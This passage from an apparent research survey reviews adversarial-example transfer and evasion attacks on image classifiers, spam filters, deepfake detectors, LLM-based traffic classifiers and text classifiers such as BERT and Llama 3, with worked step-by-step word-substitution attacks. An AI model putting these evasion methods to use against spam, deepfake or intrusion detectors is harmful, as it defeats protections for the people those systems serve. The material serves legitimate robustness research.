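Goodfellow and colleagues tested the idea by altering digits to fool a deep network, then giving them to softmax regression and an RBF network, two simpler models. Softmax regression extends logistic regression to more than two classes. An RBF network is much less linear because it responds strongly only to inputs close to patterns it has stored. When softmax regression and the deep network both misclassified a digit, they gave the same wrong answer 84.6% of the time. For the RBF network and the deep network, the figure was 54.3%. Choosing at random among the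 nine wrong digits would produce a match 11% of the time.

The difference between 84.6% and 54.3% supports the linear account, but 54.3% is still a lot of agreement for a model that is supposed to work differently. Goodfellow and colleagues suggest that the RBF network also behaves partly linearly, and accept that linearity doesn't explain all the shared mistakes. Another possible reason is that some digits look alike, so any model that misclassifies a four is likely to label it a nine.

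In another experiment, researchers averaged the predictions of twelve networks, which should cancel out weaknesses peculiar to one of them. The group misclassified 87.9% of images altered to fool just one of the twelve, compared with 91.1% of images altered to fool the whole group. The twelve networks evidently shared most of the weaknesses that the attack exploited.

*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) directly tested the central assumption of the linear account. It divided the straight line between an image and its altered version into the stretches on which a network is exactly linear. If the account were literally true, there would be only one stretch, but the paper found many, and more in the adversarial direction than in random directions. It concludes that this falsifies the assumption. That seems right for the strict version, but a network's output can bend slightly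 at many points along the line and still be nearly linear, so the result doesn't rule out the first-order formula as an approximation.

The evidence from larger images is also mixed. According to *The Relationship Between Network Similarity and Transferability of Adversarial Attacks* (2025), Liu and colleagues showed in 2017 that the weight-alignment explanation fails for models trained on ImageNet. Demontis and colleagues cite the same work as evidence that when attacks transfer between models, the models' gradients are aligned. *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks* (2025) still lists alignment with models' weights, along with model complexity, among the factors linked to transfer.

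### Shared directions

An attacker doesn't have to follow the gradient exactly. Any direction with a large enough cosine will do, and in high dimensions there can be many at right angles to one another. Tramèr and colleagues prove that the largest number of perpendicular directions that all have a cosine of at least $\alpha$ with the gradient is

$$k=\left\lfloor\frac{1}{\alpha^2}\right\rfloor,$$

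unless the input has fewer dimensions than that. If the permitted step is five times the minimum, a cosine of 0.2 is enough and there can be 25 such directions. The more of them two models have, the more likely it is that some will work on both.

They counted these directions for pairs of digit classifiers, using steps of length 5. For two fully connected networks, in which every unit receives input from every unit in the previous layer, they found an average of 44 perpendicular directions that fooled the first network. Of these, 25 also fooled the second. Random mixtures of these directions fooled the first network 99% of the time and the second 89%, so the vulnerable inputs fill a broad region rather than tiny isolated pockets.

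Convolutional networks scan an image for local patterns and are more commonly used for image recognition. With these networks, the numbers were only 15 and 2, though random mixtures still fooled the second network 63% of the time. The often-repeated figure of 25 dimensions therefore applies to one pair of simple networks, and it would also change with a different step length.

*The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (2026) orders directions by their distance to a network's boundary. It finds that this distance grows smoothly, with most of the growth in the first few directions, which suggests that there is no sharp division between vulnerable and safe directions. An attacker should therefore gain usable directions gradually as the allowed change to an input increases.

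Tramèr and colleagues also show where shared directions can come from. They averaged the threes and the sevens in a training set separately, then moved each test image a distance of 4 along the difference between the two averages, away from its own class. This attack, which requires no surrogate, cut the accuracy of a linear model from 98% to 39% and of a fully connected network from 99% to 43%. The accuracy of a convolutional network fell less, from almost 100% to 76%. Any model that relies on the obvious difference between the classes will be vulnerable to an attack along it. Lowd and Meek's list of words that are more common in legitimate mail than in spam applies a similar idea to text.

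But two models can both be accurate and easy to fool without sharing any weakness. Tramèr and colleagues added an artificial clue to images of threes and sevens. Two pixels in the middle of each image had the same sign if it was a seven and opposite signs if it was a three. A linear model can't use this clue because neither pixel is informative alone, but a quadratic model can multiply the two pixels to get the answer. Before they added the clue, over 60% of alterations transferred between the models. Afterwards, both models were still easy to fool, but the alterations no longer transferred. It is unclear whether any real dataset has the same property.

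### Patterns that people don't use

The artificial clue points to a more general explanation: alterations transfer when both models rely on the same fragile patterns in the data. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, make this argument. In their terms, a feature is any number that a model can compute from an input. With labels $y=\pm1$, a feature $f$ is useful but *non-robust* if

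$$\mathbb{E}[\,y f(x)\,]>0\qquad\text{but}\qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\delta}\,y f(x+\delta)\Big]<0.$$

Some features of an input normally indicate the right label, but small permitted changes $\delta$ can make them indicate the wrong one. For example, the number of times "meeting" occurs in an email helps a filter recognise legitimate mail, but a spammer can easily add the word. In images, such features may be faint patterns that people can't see. A model trained only to be accurate will use these features anyway, and two models trained on similar data will probably use many of the same ones.

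Their key experiment trains a network on images whose labels look wrong:

1. Train an ordinary network on the CIFAR-10 photographs, which fall into ten classes.
2. Take each training photograph, say of a dog, and alter it slightly so that the network calls it a cat.
3. Label the altered photograph "cat", although people still see a dog.
4. Train a new network on these photographs only.
5. Test it on normal photographs with their true labels.

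The alterations evidently contained patterns that help to recognise cats, because the new network should have learned nothing useful from meaningless noise. When the researchers chose the wrong labels at random, the network got 63.3% of the test photographs right, compared with 10% for guessing. In a harder test, they always replaced a given class with the same wrong one, so that learning from anything visible in the photographs would lead to the wrong answer, and the network still got 43.7% right.

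To connect this with transfer, they trained five network designs on the harder version. The original network's adversarial examples more often fooled the designs that had learned more from the altered photographs. The theory predicts this, though five designs is a small sample.

Other researchers challenged the experiment. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, found that the alterations also contain faint traces of ordinary, robust features, which could account for at least 23.5 percentage points of the 88% accuracy in the version with random labels. Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, trained a network on unaltered images that were all mislabeled, and it still did well on the original test. He argues that the result of Ilyas and colleagues is a special case of learning from a model's errors. If so, good accuracy after training on wrong labels doesn't prove that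 the useful information was in the alterations.

*Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (Nakkiran, 2019) constructed adversarial examples that don't transfer. Each step of the attack pushed one network towards the wrong class while keeping ten others on the right one. Nakkiran then tested the altered images on a newly trained network that the attack had not used, and repeated the training experiment with them.

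| | Standard attack | Attack designed not to transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Fools the network it was designed for | 99.6% | 98.6% |
| Fools a new network in the same way | 52.1% | 0.8% |
| Accuracy of a network trained on the altered images, by true labels | 23.7% | 2.5% |

So some of a network's weaknesses don't transfer to other networks. Nakkiran calls these "bugs". They can arise even if the data contain no fragile patterns. In one demonstration, a network learned to tell nearly black images from nearly white ones using training data in which 10% of the labels were wrong. Fitting the wrong labels contorted its decision boundary so much that changing each pixel by 0.01 was enough to flip almost any answer.

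Ilyas and colleagues replied that they had never claimed that all adversarial examples come from features, and that Nakkiran's experiment supports their account of transfer, since the examples that didn't transfer also taught a new network nothing useful. The result weakens the claim in their title, but it strengthens the link between transfer and patterns in the data. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) now distinguishes examples that exploit non-robust features from "adversarial bugs", which are blind spots specific to one set of weights.

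The features account also helps to explain why alterations made with *adversarially trained* surrogates often transfer better than those made with ordinary ones. Adversarially trained models have learned from altered images with correct labels in order to resist attack. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) proposes that the small patterns ordinary networks use are entangled with larger ones that people can recognise. An adversarially trained surrogate relies on the larger patterns, and disturbing those would disturb the small ones too.

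*Defense That Attacks* (2025) found something similar by mapping which parts of an image influenced each model. Ordinary models often relied on small areas, which made the alterations specific to one model, while adversarially trained models relied more on meaningful parts of the image. Alterations made with ordinary surrogates still transferred well to similar models, such as a larger version of the same network, because they had learned nearly the same features. An attacker who can't guess the target's design needs a surrogate whose alterations fool a wider range of models.

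The same reasoning favours using several surrogates. Nakkiran removed the part of an alteration that is common across networks by making the alteration harmless to ten other networks. An attacker can do the opposite by averaging the gradients of several networks, which reinforces what they share and cancels much of what is peculiar to each. Demontis and colleagues cite several studies in which averaging improved transfer, and say that a single, strongly regularised surrogate has a similar effect with less computation.

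## How reliable is transfer when it is measured carefully?

Smoother surrogates and groups of surrogates make transfer more likely, but published success rates for image attacks range from almost zero to almost 100%. Much of that spread comes from how researchers set up the test and what they count.

### One attack, several success rates

The toy filter computes $z_T=-1, 1, 2, 3, 4$ and $5$ for six spam emails. It blocks an email when $z_T$ is 0 or more, so it already misses the first. A spammer who follows the good surrogate's gradient lowers $z_T$ by 2.22 with a step of 1 and by 4.44 with a step of 2. If the spammer instead takes a step of 1 using the bad surrogate, which treats "meeting" as a sign of spam, none of the blocked emails get through.

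| What the researcher reports | Emails that get through | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Good surrogate, step of 1, all emails | 3 of 6 | 50% |
| Good surrogate, step of 1, only emails blocked before | 2 of 5 | 40% |
| Good surrogate, step of 2, only emails blocked before | 4 of 5 | 80% |
| Bad surrogate, step of 1, only emails blocked before | 0 of 5 | 0% |
| Average of the two surrogates, step of 1 | | 20% |
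| Either surrogate works, step of 1 | 2 of 5 | 40% |

In the last row, the spammer gets two attempts at each email. More attempts help only if they fail on different emails. If five attempts were independent and each had a 40% chance of success, at least one would succeed 92% of the time, but repeating the good surrogate's attack five times would get the same two emails through.

To make a transfer rate meaningful, researchers should:

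- count only inputs that the target classified correctly before the alteration;
- state the limit on the alteration, and test more than one limit;
- try random changes of the same size, since the surrogate contributes little if those work nearly as well;
- leave the surrogate itself out of the average, and report each pair of surrogate and target;
- state how many attempts the attacker gets, and whether the attacker can see which one worked;
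- compare a new attack with the best earlier ones under the same conditions.

### A benchmark of image attacks

Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, sorted more than a hundred attacks into six kinds and compared them under common settings. They altered 1,000 photographs, usually with a ResNet-50 surrogate, changing each pixel by at most 16/255, about 6% of the range from black to white. They tested the altered photographs on 13 models: ResNet-50 itself, seven other ordinary networks and five defended ones. The table shows the best method of each kind, with a separate column for the vision transformer ViT.

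| Kind of attack | What the attacker works on | Best method | Average over 13 models | ViT alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient-based | How each step uses the gradient, for example by adding momentum from earlier steps | MEF | 77.5% | 68.4% |
| Input transformation | The image, which the attacker resizes, rotates or mixes before computing the gradient | OPS | 91.2% | 90.6% |
| Advanced objective | The goal, for example disrupting the surrogate's internal features | BFA | 71.6% | 52.7% |
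| Generation-based | A separate network that produces the alterations | LTP | 75.1% | 53.5% |
| Model-related | The surrogate's internal calculations or training | DRA | 86.4% | 75.3% |
| Ensemble-based | Several surrogates at once | MBA | 74.1% | 53.7% |

By comparison, a basic attack that repeats small gradient steps averaged 27.7%, and fooled ViT only 7.5% of the time.

Some newer methods performed worse than older ones. AI-FGTM and AdaMSI-FGM, for example, averaged 36.3% and 39.9%, while the earlier VMI-FGSM averaged 52.7%. Wang, Ge and colleagues blame unfair comparisons that left out relevant earlier attacks. They also object to comparing input transformations with gradient-based attacks, which are often weaker.

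The benchmark has problems of its own. Its averages include the surrogate, which nearly every attack fools. It also counts every altered image that a model gets wrong as a success, even if the model would have got the original wrong too. An adversarially trained network misclassified 39.7% of the images from the basic attack and 47.6% of those from MEF, although MEF fooled the other ordinary networks more than four times as often as the basic attack did. The gap is probably this small because the network would have got most of that 39.7% wrong without any attack.

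### Several surrogates at once

An attacker with several surrogates can average their predicted probabilities, raw scores or losses, then follow the gradient of the average. In the benchmark, an attack using a plain ensemble of four convolutional networks fooled the four vision transformers 54% of the time on average, compared with 23% for the corresponding attack using ResNet-50 alone.

Some methods save compute by deriving many surrogates from one network, but they can do much worse than a plain ensemble. Ghost Networks, which makes random changes inside the network, averaged 43.9% over the 13 models, against 66.8% for the plain ensemble. MBA fine-tunes a surrogate once and then samples many plausible sets of weights, and it did better than both, at 74.1%.

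Wang, Ge and colleagues also conclude that attackers should adjust the surrogates' influence during the attack instead of weighting them equally. Their figures hardly support this, since three of the four methods they cite scored below the plain ensemble and the fourth beat it by 0.3 percentage points. A single surrogate is also sometimes enough. OPS fooled the four transformers 95% of the time using only ResNet-50.

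### What happens with smaller changes

In *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, a different team (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) re-tested seven attacks on 500 photographs that every model in the comparison classified correctly. The surrogate was again ResNet-50, and the averages cover only the targets, which were three other networks. The team tested a limit of 4/255 as well as the usual 16/255, and also tried *targeted* attacks, which succeed only if the target gives a particular wrong label. PGD in the table is a simple attack that repeats small gradient steps.

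| Attack | Any wrong label, 16/255 | Any wrong label, 4/255 | Chosen wrong label, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 6.2% | 2.8% | 0.0% |
| MEF | 49.4% | 8.6% | 1.6% |
| OPS | 71.9% | 14.3% | 11.7% |

At 4/255 with any wrong label allowed, all seven attacks still fooled the surrogate, ResNet-50, at least 94% of the time, but few of the changes they found transferred. The drop for targeted attacks doesn't apply to a classifier with only two labels, such as a spam filter.

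Wang, Zheng and colleagues argue that a limit of 16/255 exaggerates transfer, because changes that large can damage an image enough to confuse many models that share no particular weakness. This is probably only a small part of the explanation. PGD fooled the targets just 6.2% of the time under the same limit, so large changes aren't enough by themselves. An attacker also doesn't care why an altered image works, as long as people still see the intended content. The smaller limit is more relevant when the attacker has to avoid being noticed.

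The choice of surrogate had an even larger effect than the choice of attack. With an adversarially trained Swin-B network as the surrogate, plain PGD fooled ordinary targets 78.5% of the time at 16/255. OPS with ResNet-50 had a lower success rate, though the set of targets was slightly different.

Attacks did not always transfer between models with the same architecture. At 4/255, PGD perturbations computed on an ordinary ResNet-50 fooled an adversarially trained ResNet-50 only 0.4% of the time. Even PGD with full knowledge of the target succeeded only 32.2% of the time. To account for the target's robustness, the team also divides the transfer rate by the full-knowledge rate. The result is about 1%, so transfer was still very poor.

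The study also reports a much higher figure, from an experiment with *purifiers*, programs that try to clean an image before a classifier sees it. Alterations prepared with one purifier defeated eight others 79% of the time at 4/255. However, every purifier passed its images to the same ResNet-50 classifier, and the attacker had full access to that classifier. The researchers chose this setup to isolate the effect of the purifiers, so the 79% doesn't estimate the success rate of an attacker who has to guess the whole system. The 79% also includes some ordinary errors, since the purifiers led the classifier to mislabel about 7% of unaltered images.

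### Sixty deepfake detectors

*What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (Mamede, Neto and Sequeira, 2026) tests which similarities between surrogate and target matter for transfer. The study trained 60 detectors of manipulated face images, one for every combination of six network designs, two kinds of pretraining (general photographs or face recognition) and five sets of training data. Each detector served as a surrogate for every other, giving $60\times59=3{,}540$ ordered pairs. The order matters because an attack can transfer well from A to B but badly from B to A.

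Two attacks altered 2,000 fake images by up to 8/255 to make detectors classify them as real. The results count only the fakes that the target had caught before they were altered. AutoAttack combines several standard attacks. CW–EOT searches for a change that still works when the image is slightly rotated, shifted, resized or covered in noise, and it pushes the score past the threshold by a margin. Both attacks fooled the surrogate more than 99% of the time.

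To estimate the effect of one shared property, the researchers compared pairs that had it with pairs that didn't, holding the other known properties fixed.

| Property shared by surrogate and target | Gain under AutoAttack | Gain under CW–EOT |
|---|---|---|
| Exact network design | 22.3 points | 13.5 points |
| Pretraining | 9.4 points | 21.3 points |
| Training data | 3.2 points | 19.0 points |
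| Broad family (convolutional or transformer) | 3.7 points | 7.1 points |

An attacker using AutoAttack should therefore look for a surrogate whose network design is similar to the target's, while one using CW–EOT should look for similar pretraining and data. Mamede and colleagues suggest that the attacks exploit different kinds of shared weakness, but they didn't measure the detectors' gradients to check. They also trained each detector only once, so they can't tell how much the results would vary between training runs.

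Averaged over all the surrogates, AutoAttack succeeded 7.2% of the time and CW–EOT 19.5%. But for 96.4% of the fakes that a typical target had caught, at least one combination of surrogate and attack produced a version that got through. The figure was still 64.5% when the researchers excluded surrogates with the target's design or its full training data. The averages are much lower because a few well-matched surrogates can be very effective while most are nearly useless, and because different surrogates succeed on different images.

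The 64.5% is an upper bound, as the researchers say, because they chose the best surrogate for each image in hindsight. Judging by their exclusion rules, each target had 30 or 40 eligible surrogates, so two attacks gave 60 or 80 attempts per image. If attempts were independent, a 5% chance of success on each would give a 95% chance of at least one success in 60. The actual figure is lower because many attempts fail on the same images. The restricted surrogates could also still share the target's pretraining, which was one of the properties that helped transfer most.

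### An attacker with one attempt

An attacker who can send 60 versions of an image has little need to know in advance which will work. *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?* (Katzir and Elovici, 2021) considers attackers for whom one failure is a disaster, such as a person trying to get past an airport's face recognition system. An 80% chance of success would be too low for that person, who needs to know whether a particular altered image will fool a particular target.

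The researchers gave the attacker nearly everything except the target's weights. They trained a surrogate to recognise handwritten digits, then trained 100 targets with the same design and data, changing only the random starting weights. They made 100 altered versions of each of 1,000 digits, and on average an altered digit fooled 8% of the targets. In a similar test with small colour photographs, the average was 36%.

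They then trained two surrogates for the photographs, again differing only in their starting weights, and made matching alterations with each. The two versions had the same outcome 80% of the time, but mostly because neither fooled the target. Excluding those shared failures, agreement was 27%. These percentages imply that about 73 of every 100 cases were shared failures and that the surrogates agreed on only about 7 of the other 27. So many failures are hard to reconcile with the earlier average of 36%, although this test used a new random selection of photographs. When success also required the target to give the same wrong label as the surrogate, agreement was 82% with shared failures included and 14% without them.

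An attacker with one attempt can't rely on a single surrogate, even one trained exactly as the target was. Whether an altered input fools the target may depend on the random weights the surrogate started from.

Katzir and Elovici call it "practically impossible" to predict whether an adversarial input will transfer. Their experiments probably overstate the difficulty, because their attack leaves images very close to the surrogate's decision boundary instead of pushing them well past it.

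The spread of their results also suggests that some outcomes are predictable. On average, an alteration to a photograph fooled 36% of the 100 targets, with a standard deviation of 45 percentage points. This is possible only if more than half of the alterations fooled fewer than 10 targets or more than 90. An attacker could train a set of practice targets and keep the alterations that fooled nearly all of them.

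To learn much about which image to choose, though, the attacker would need a panel of the same type of model as the real target. When the researchers tried the altered digits on 100 random forests, the average success rate rose from 8% to 74%, but an alteration's success against the networks was only weakly correlated (0.24) with its success against the forests.

The researchers infer that defenders can probably ignore transfer attacks when a failed attempt has serious consequences for the attacker. This doesn't apply to spam filters, because a spammer loses almost nothing when an email is blocked.

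### Language models that classify network traffic

Success rates can also mislead when any change to an input can easily make the target misclassify it. *Controllability-Aware Adversarial Examples Against LLM-Based Network Traffic Classifiers* (Li, 2026) tested systems that sort records of network traffic into normal activity and types of attack. The surrogate was XGBoost, a large group of decision trees, trained on public labeled data without querying any target. Li altered only features that a sender controls directly, such as the number of bytes sent, and tried the same altered records on seven language models, which read each record as text; LightGBM, another group of trees; and a conventional neural network.

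| Dataset | Language models | LightGBM | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSL-KDD | 28.6% | 32.0% | 0.9% |
| UNSW-NB15 | 29.3% | 32.7% | 6.4% |
| CIC-IDS-2018 | 69.1% | 47.8% | 22.2% |
| RT-IoT2022 | 54.0% | 7.5% | 1.4% |
| HIKARI-2021 | 30.8% | 44.1% | 3.9% |

The language models look more vulnerable than the average of the two conventional classifiers on all five datasets. Compared with LightGBM alone, they are clearly more vulnerable on two datasets, about equally vulnerable on two and less vulnerable on one. Li points out that the neural network's low rates may only mean that attacks made using tree-based models transfer badly to it.

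A control with random changes casts more doubt on the language models' figures. On RT-IoT2022, attacks guided by the surrogate fooled LLaMA3-8B 60.7% of the time, but random changes of the same size fooled it 45.2% of the time, so about three-quarters of the success required no surrogate. When Li presented the records as JSON instead, random changes worked slightly better than guided ones.

This may also be why the type of surrogate hardly mattered. Trees, a neural network and logistic regression all had average success rates of about 50% across eight combinations of language model and dataset. Allowing larger changes to the inputs also had little effect. On RT-IoT2022, raising the limit from 1% to 50% of each feature's range increased the language models' error rate only from 46.6% to 58.3%.

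Some of the changes would be impossible in real traffic, such as turning a packet count into a fraction. In a test on NSL-KDD, rounding such numbers cut the success rate by 22% to 26% at the larger limits. Li also didn't check whether the altered traffic would still do what the attacker wanted. The results are therefore better evidence that these language models are fragile than that attacks transfer to them reliably.

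### A guarantee and its conditions

Chistyakova and Pautov (2026), in *Contract And Conquer*, try to replace a success rate with a proof that the attack will eventually work. Their attacker can query the target:

1. Choose an image to alter, send it and 299 similar images to the target, and train a small surrogate on the answers.
2. Alter the chosen image until it fools the surrogate, then send it to the target.
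3. If the target isn't fooled, add the altered image and the target's answer to the surrogate's training data.
4. Retrain the surrogate, search again in a smaller region around the failed image, and repeat.

The proof relies on a conflict that builds up if the attack keeps failing. After each failure, the surrogate learns to classify the failed image correctly with a margin of at least $\varepsilon$. The next altered image must fool the surrogate, so the surrogate's scores have to change substantially between the two images. If the scores can't change faster than some rate $\gamma$, the images can't be very close together. But each round multiplies the permitted distance by a factor $t<1$. The images would eventually have to be closer than they can be, so the attack must succeed by the time the number of rounds $r$ satisfies

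$$\delta\,\gamma\,t^{\,r}\le\varepsilon,$$

where $\delta$ is the original limit on the alteration. In the experiments, $\delta=0.125$ and $t=0.99$. With invented values of $\gamma=10$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, the bound would be about 250 rounds.

The proof needs three assumptions: the surrogate fits every answer with the required margin, its scores change at a limited rate, and the attacker can fool it in every round. The third is the most demanding, because the search region keeps shrinking around images that the surrogate has just learned to classify correctly. If no alteration within the limit fools the target, the attack can't succeed, so at least one assumption must fail. Chistyakova and Pautov say that an attacker can check the assumptions in practice, but they leave reducing the dependence on the third to future work.

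The method fooled the target on all 100 test images in each of eight experiments. Several attacks that search on the target directly, with no such guarantee, also reached 100% in some of the experiments, though the new method usually needed smaller changes. But against a ResNet-50 that classified large photographs and returned only labels, the largest pixel change in each image averaged 15% of the range, more than twice the benchmark's limit. The method also used about 290 to 490 queries per image, and the person at the airport can't send the face recognition system hundreds of test photographs first.

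## How are text classifiers evaded by querying them directly?

The best-known attacks on text classifiers don't need a surrogate. The attacker sends the target successive versions of a text and keeps the changes that move its output toward the answer the attacker wants. The attacker can also run the same search on a surrogate.

### Why words are harder to change than pixels

Small gradient steps suit pixels better than words, because there is no word 1% of the way from "good" to "bad". A neural network turns each word into a list of numbers, its *embedding*, and an attacker who knows the weights can calculate which way to shift those numbers. But the result almost never matches the embedding of a real word. *Black-box Generation of Adversarial Text Sequences to Evade Deep Learning Classifiers* (Gao, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2018) points out that the attacker then has to use a nearby word,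 which may have nothing to do with the original.

Liang, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Text Classification Can be Fooled*, tried the fast gradient sign method on a description of a Suzuki motorcycle, using a classifier that reads text character by character. The attack changed the label from a means of transport to a company, but it garbled the text, which now began "bgaaeaTheaSuzukicDR-Z400".

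Changing a word can also change the true label. If an attacker replaces "worst" with "better" in a film review and the classifier switches from negative to positive, the new label is probably correct. Li, Ji and colleagues (2018) note in *TextBugger* that some embeddings place these two words close together because they occur in similar sentences.

### Ranking words, then replacing them

Take the review "A slow start, but the ending is wonderful", and suppose that the target gives it a score of 0.86, where anything above 0.5 means "positive". With 50 possible replacements for each of the four main words, there are nearly 6.8 million versions to try. Most attacks avoid this by first finding out which words matter. If $T_y(x)$ is the target's score for its current label $y$, the importance of word $w_i$ is the drop in that score when the attacker deletes the word:

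$$I(w_i)=T_y(x)-T_y(x\setminus w_i)$$

| Word deleted | Score | Importance |
|---|---|---|
| wonderful | 0.55 | 0.31 |
| ending | 0.79 | 0.07 |
| start | 0.84 | 0.02 |
| slow | 0.93 | −0.07 |

The attacker then tries synonyms for each word on the list in turn. For "wonderful", suppose "superb" gives 0.82, "marvellous" 0.78 and "terrific" 0.61. None of them flips the label, so the attacker keeps "terrific", which has the lowest score, and moves on to "ending". "Finale" gives 0.58, "finish" 0.53 and "conclusion" 0.46. The target now labels "A slow start, but the conclusion is terrific" negative, although a reader would still call it positive.

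This took 15 queries: one for the original, eight for the deletions (including "a", "but", "the" and "is", which the attacker then does not replace, to keep the sentence grammatical) and six for the replacements. The search is greedy, so it never goes back to test whether "superb" would have worked better in combination with "conclusion".

### From hand-made edits to automatic synonyms

Liang and colleagues ranked words by blanking them out with spaces. In a description of the television series *Edward & Mrs. Simpson*, blanking "television" cut the classifier's confidence in the label "film" from 95.5% to 53.3%. They then inserted phrases, removed inessential words and introduced common misspellings such as "flim", largely by hand, which took about 15 minutes per text. Adding the word "historic" to a description of the Uganda Securities Exchange changed the classifier's label from company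 to building. Some insertions were invented facts, such as a light aircraft's appearance in a romantic film, which kept the topic the same but made the text false.

Gao and colleagues automated both stages in an attack called DeepWordBug, which relies on misspellings. A classifier that reads whole words has a limited dictionary and treats everything outside it as the same "unknown" word. If "heart" is misspelled as "herat", the classifier processes it as unknown, though a person can still read it easily. On average, DeepWordBug cut the accuracy of an LSTM, a network that reads a text word by word, by 68%.

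TextBugger added a step before the word ranking. It first finds the sentences that matter most, so that it needn't test every word in a long document. For each important word, it also tries adding a space, deleting a letter, swapping two letters, substituting a lookalike character (such as a zero for an "o") and replacing the word with a similar one, then keeps the most damaging edit. Li, Ji and colleagues report a 100% success rate on film reviews against Amazon's commercial sentiment service.

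*ReinforceBug* (2021), which presents a rival attack, calls TextBugger's success rate an overestimate. In its tests, TextBugger changed more than 59% of the words on average, and 98% of the web addresses in a collection of tweets. A spammer gains nothing from a message whose link no longer works. However, *Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) lists only 6.9% of words changed for TextBugger on film reviews, so the amount of change must depend heavily on the data and settings.

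Jin and colleagues' own attack, TextFooler, replaces whole words and does more to preserve the meaning. For each important word, it takes up to 50 nearby words from an embedding built to place synonyms close together and opposites far apart. It discards any that are a different part of speech or that make the sentence too different from the original, as scored by a sentence-similarity program. If several replacements change the classifier's label, it picks the one that keeps the sentence closest to the original. The table shows the results against BERT.

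| Texts | Average length in words | Accuracy before and after | Words changed | Queries per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film-review sentences | 20 | 86.0%, 11.5% | 16.7% | 166 |
| News items | 43 | 94.2%, 12.5% | 22.0% | 357 |
| Yelp reviews | 152 | 97.0%, 6.6% | 13.9% | 827 |
| IMDB film reviews | 215 | 90.9%, 13.6% | 6.1% | 1,134 |
| Real and fake news articles | 885 | 97.8%, 19.3% | 11.7% | 4,403 |

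The ranking matters a great deal. When Jin and colleagues replaced the same share of words in random order, BERT's accuracy on the film-review sentences fell only to 68.3%. The attack's success rate was about 21%, compared with 87% when the ranking was used.

### Finding the important words with fewer queries

An attacker who deletes each word in turn to find the influential ones uses one query per word before changing anything. BinarySelect, a method from early 2025, instead removes each half of the text in turn, keeps the half whose removal lowers the score more, and splits that half again. It can find an influential word in a 200-word review in about 16 queries. But it can choose the wrong half at the first split if the decisive word is in a half whose other words matter little.

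*Overcoming Black-box Attack Inefficiency with Hybrid and Dynamic Select Algorithms* (Belde, Ramkumar and Rusert, 2025) combines the two approaches. One version removes whole sentences to find the most influential one, splits that sentence into thirds if it is long, and tests single words once the piece is short enough. The table compares this version with word-by-word ranking on IMDB reviews, counting queries for successful attacks only.

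| Target | Word by word: queries (success rate) | Sentences first: queries (success rate) |
|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | 425 (99%) | 362 (98%) |
| DeBERTa | 303 (70%) | 302 (71%) |
| GPT-2 | 593 (90%) | 443 (98%) |
| GPT-Neo | 462 (98%) | 445 (98%) |
| T5 | 412 (99%) | 368 (98%) |
| Llama 3 | 430 (98%) | 454 (97%) |

The gain is large for GPT-2, moderate for DistilBERT and T5, and absent for DeBERTa and Llama 3. On DistilBERT, the number of queries fell to 362, 15% fewer than with plain word-by-word ranking. Belde and colleagues highlight a larger fall, from 484, but that comparison is with BinarySelect, which did worse than word-by-word ranking there.

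Better ranking can eliminate only some of the queries, because the attacker also needs queries to test replacements. IMDB reviews average 215 words, so at one query per word, ranking accounts for roughly half of the 425 queries against DistilBERT but only about a fifth of the 1,134 in TextFooler's attack on BERT.

### When the target returns only a label

All of these attacks need the classifier's scores. With hard-label access, an attacker sees only the predicted label. If the attacker deletes each word in turn from "A slow start, but the ending is wonderful", the classifier returns "positive" all eight times, and the attacker learns nothing about which word to change.

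Many hard-label methods therefore start from a text that is already misclassified. The attacker replaces many words until the label flips, perhaps producing "A sluggish opening, but the conclusion is terrific", and then moves the text back towards the original while the label stays wrong. Restoring "slow" and "start" might leave the label negative, but restoring "wonderful" might turn it positive again. One such method, HLBB, keeps a population of altered texts and produces new ones from the best. Another hard-label method, LimeAttack, trains a small surrogate to imitate the target only around the text being attacked, and uses it to estimate which words matter.

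Liang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *PivotAttack*, argue that starting far from the original wastes queries. Their attack starts from the original and looks for a small set of words $S$ that holds the label in place:

$$p_S=P\big(T(z)=T(x)\ \big|\ z\text{ keeps every word in }S\big)$$

Here $z$ is a version of the text $x$ in which the attacker has randomly changed words outside $S$. If the label stays the same under nearly all such changes, the target probably relies on the words in $S$. The attacker adds words to $S$ one at a time until $p_S$ reaches 0.85, then replaces the words in $S$ with near synonyms. This method can find words that matter only in combination, which a word-by-word ranking may miss. In one review, "great" reached the threshold only together with "character".

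To save queries, the attack samples most often from the candidate sets that are hardest to tell apart. With the settings used in the experiments, the sampling method has a statistical guarantee of finding, with a probability of at least 15%, a set whose $p_S$ is within 0.9 of the best available. That guarantee is almost meaningless, so the attack is better judged by its results, shown here for a limit of 100 queries per text. The Qwen2.5 model is a small language model fine-tuned for each task.

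| Texts | BERT: PivotAttack | BERT: best of seven rivals | Qwen2.5: PivotAttack | Qwen2.5: best of seven rivals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film-review sentences (MR) | 47.5% | 41.3% | 32.1% | 30.0% |
| Film-review sentences (SST-2) | 30.6% | 27.2% | 29.6% | 26.8% |
| Amazon reviews | 15.5% | 16.3% | 6.5% | 6.3% |
| Yelp reviews | 9.7% | 9.7% | 3.9% | 3.7% |
| Yahoo questions, ten topics | 39.7% | 39.0% | 46.2% | 45.8% |

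PivotAttack is usually ahead, but often by less than a percentage point. Its most striking result, 93.5% on Yahoo questions, was against Qwen2.5 without fine-tuning, which had classified only 23.7% of the unaltered questions correctly. Searching for $S$ also helps less than one might expect. Against an LSTM on the MR sentences, the success rate was 50.6% with the search and 46% with a randomly chosen set.

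### What extra queries buy

An attacker can usually raise the success rate by making more queries, but the number needed rises steeply. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, ran two searches against BERT with the same rules about which replacements were allowed. TextFooler's greedy search fooled the classifier on 91.1% of film-review sentences, averaging 77 queries. A genetic search, which breeds altered texts as HLBB does, reached 95.0% but averaged 3,226 queries.

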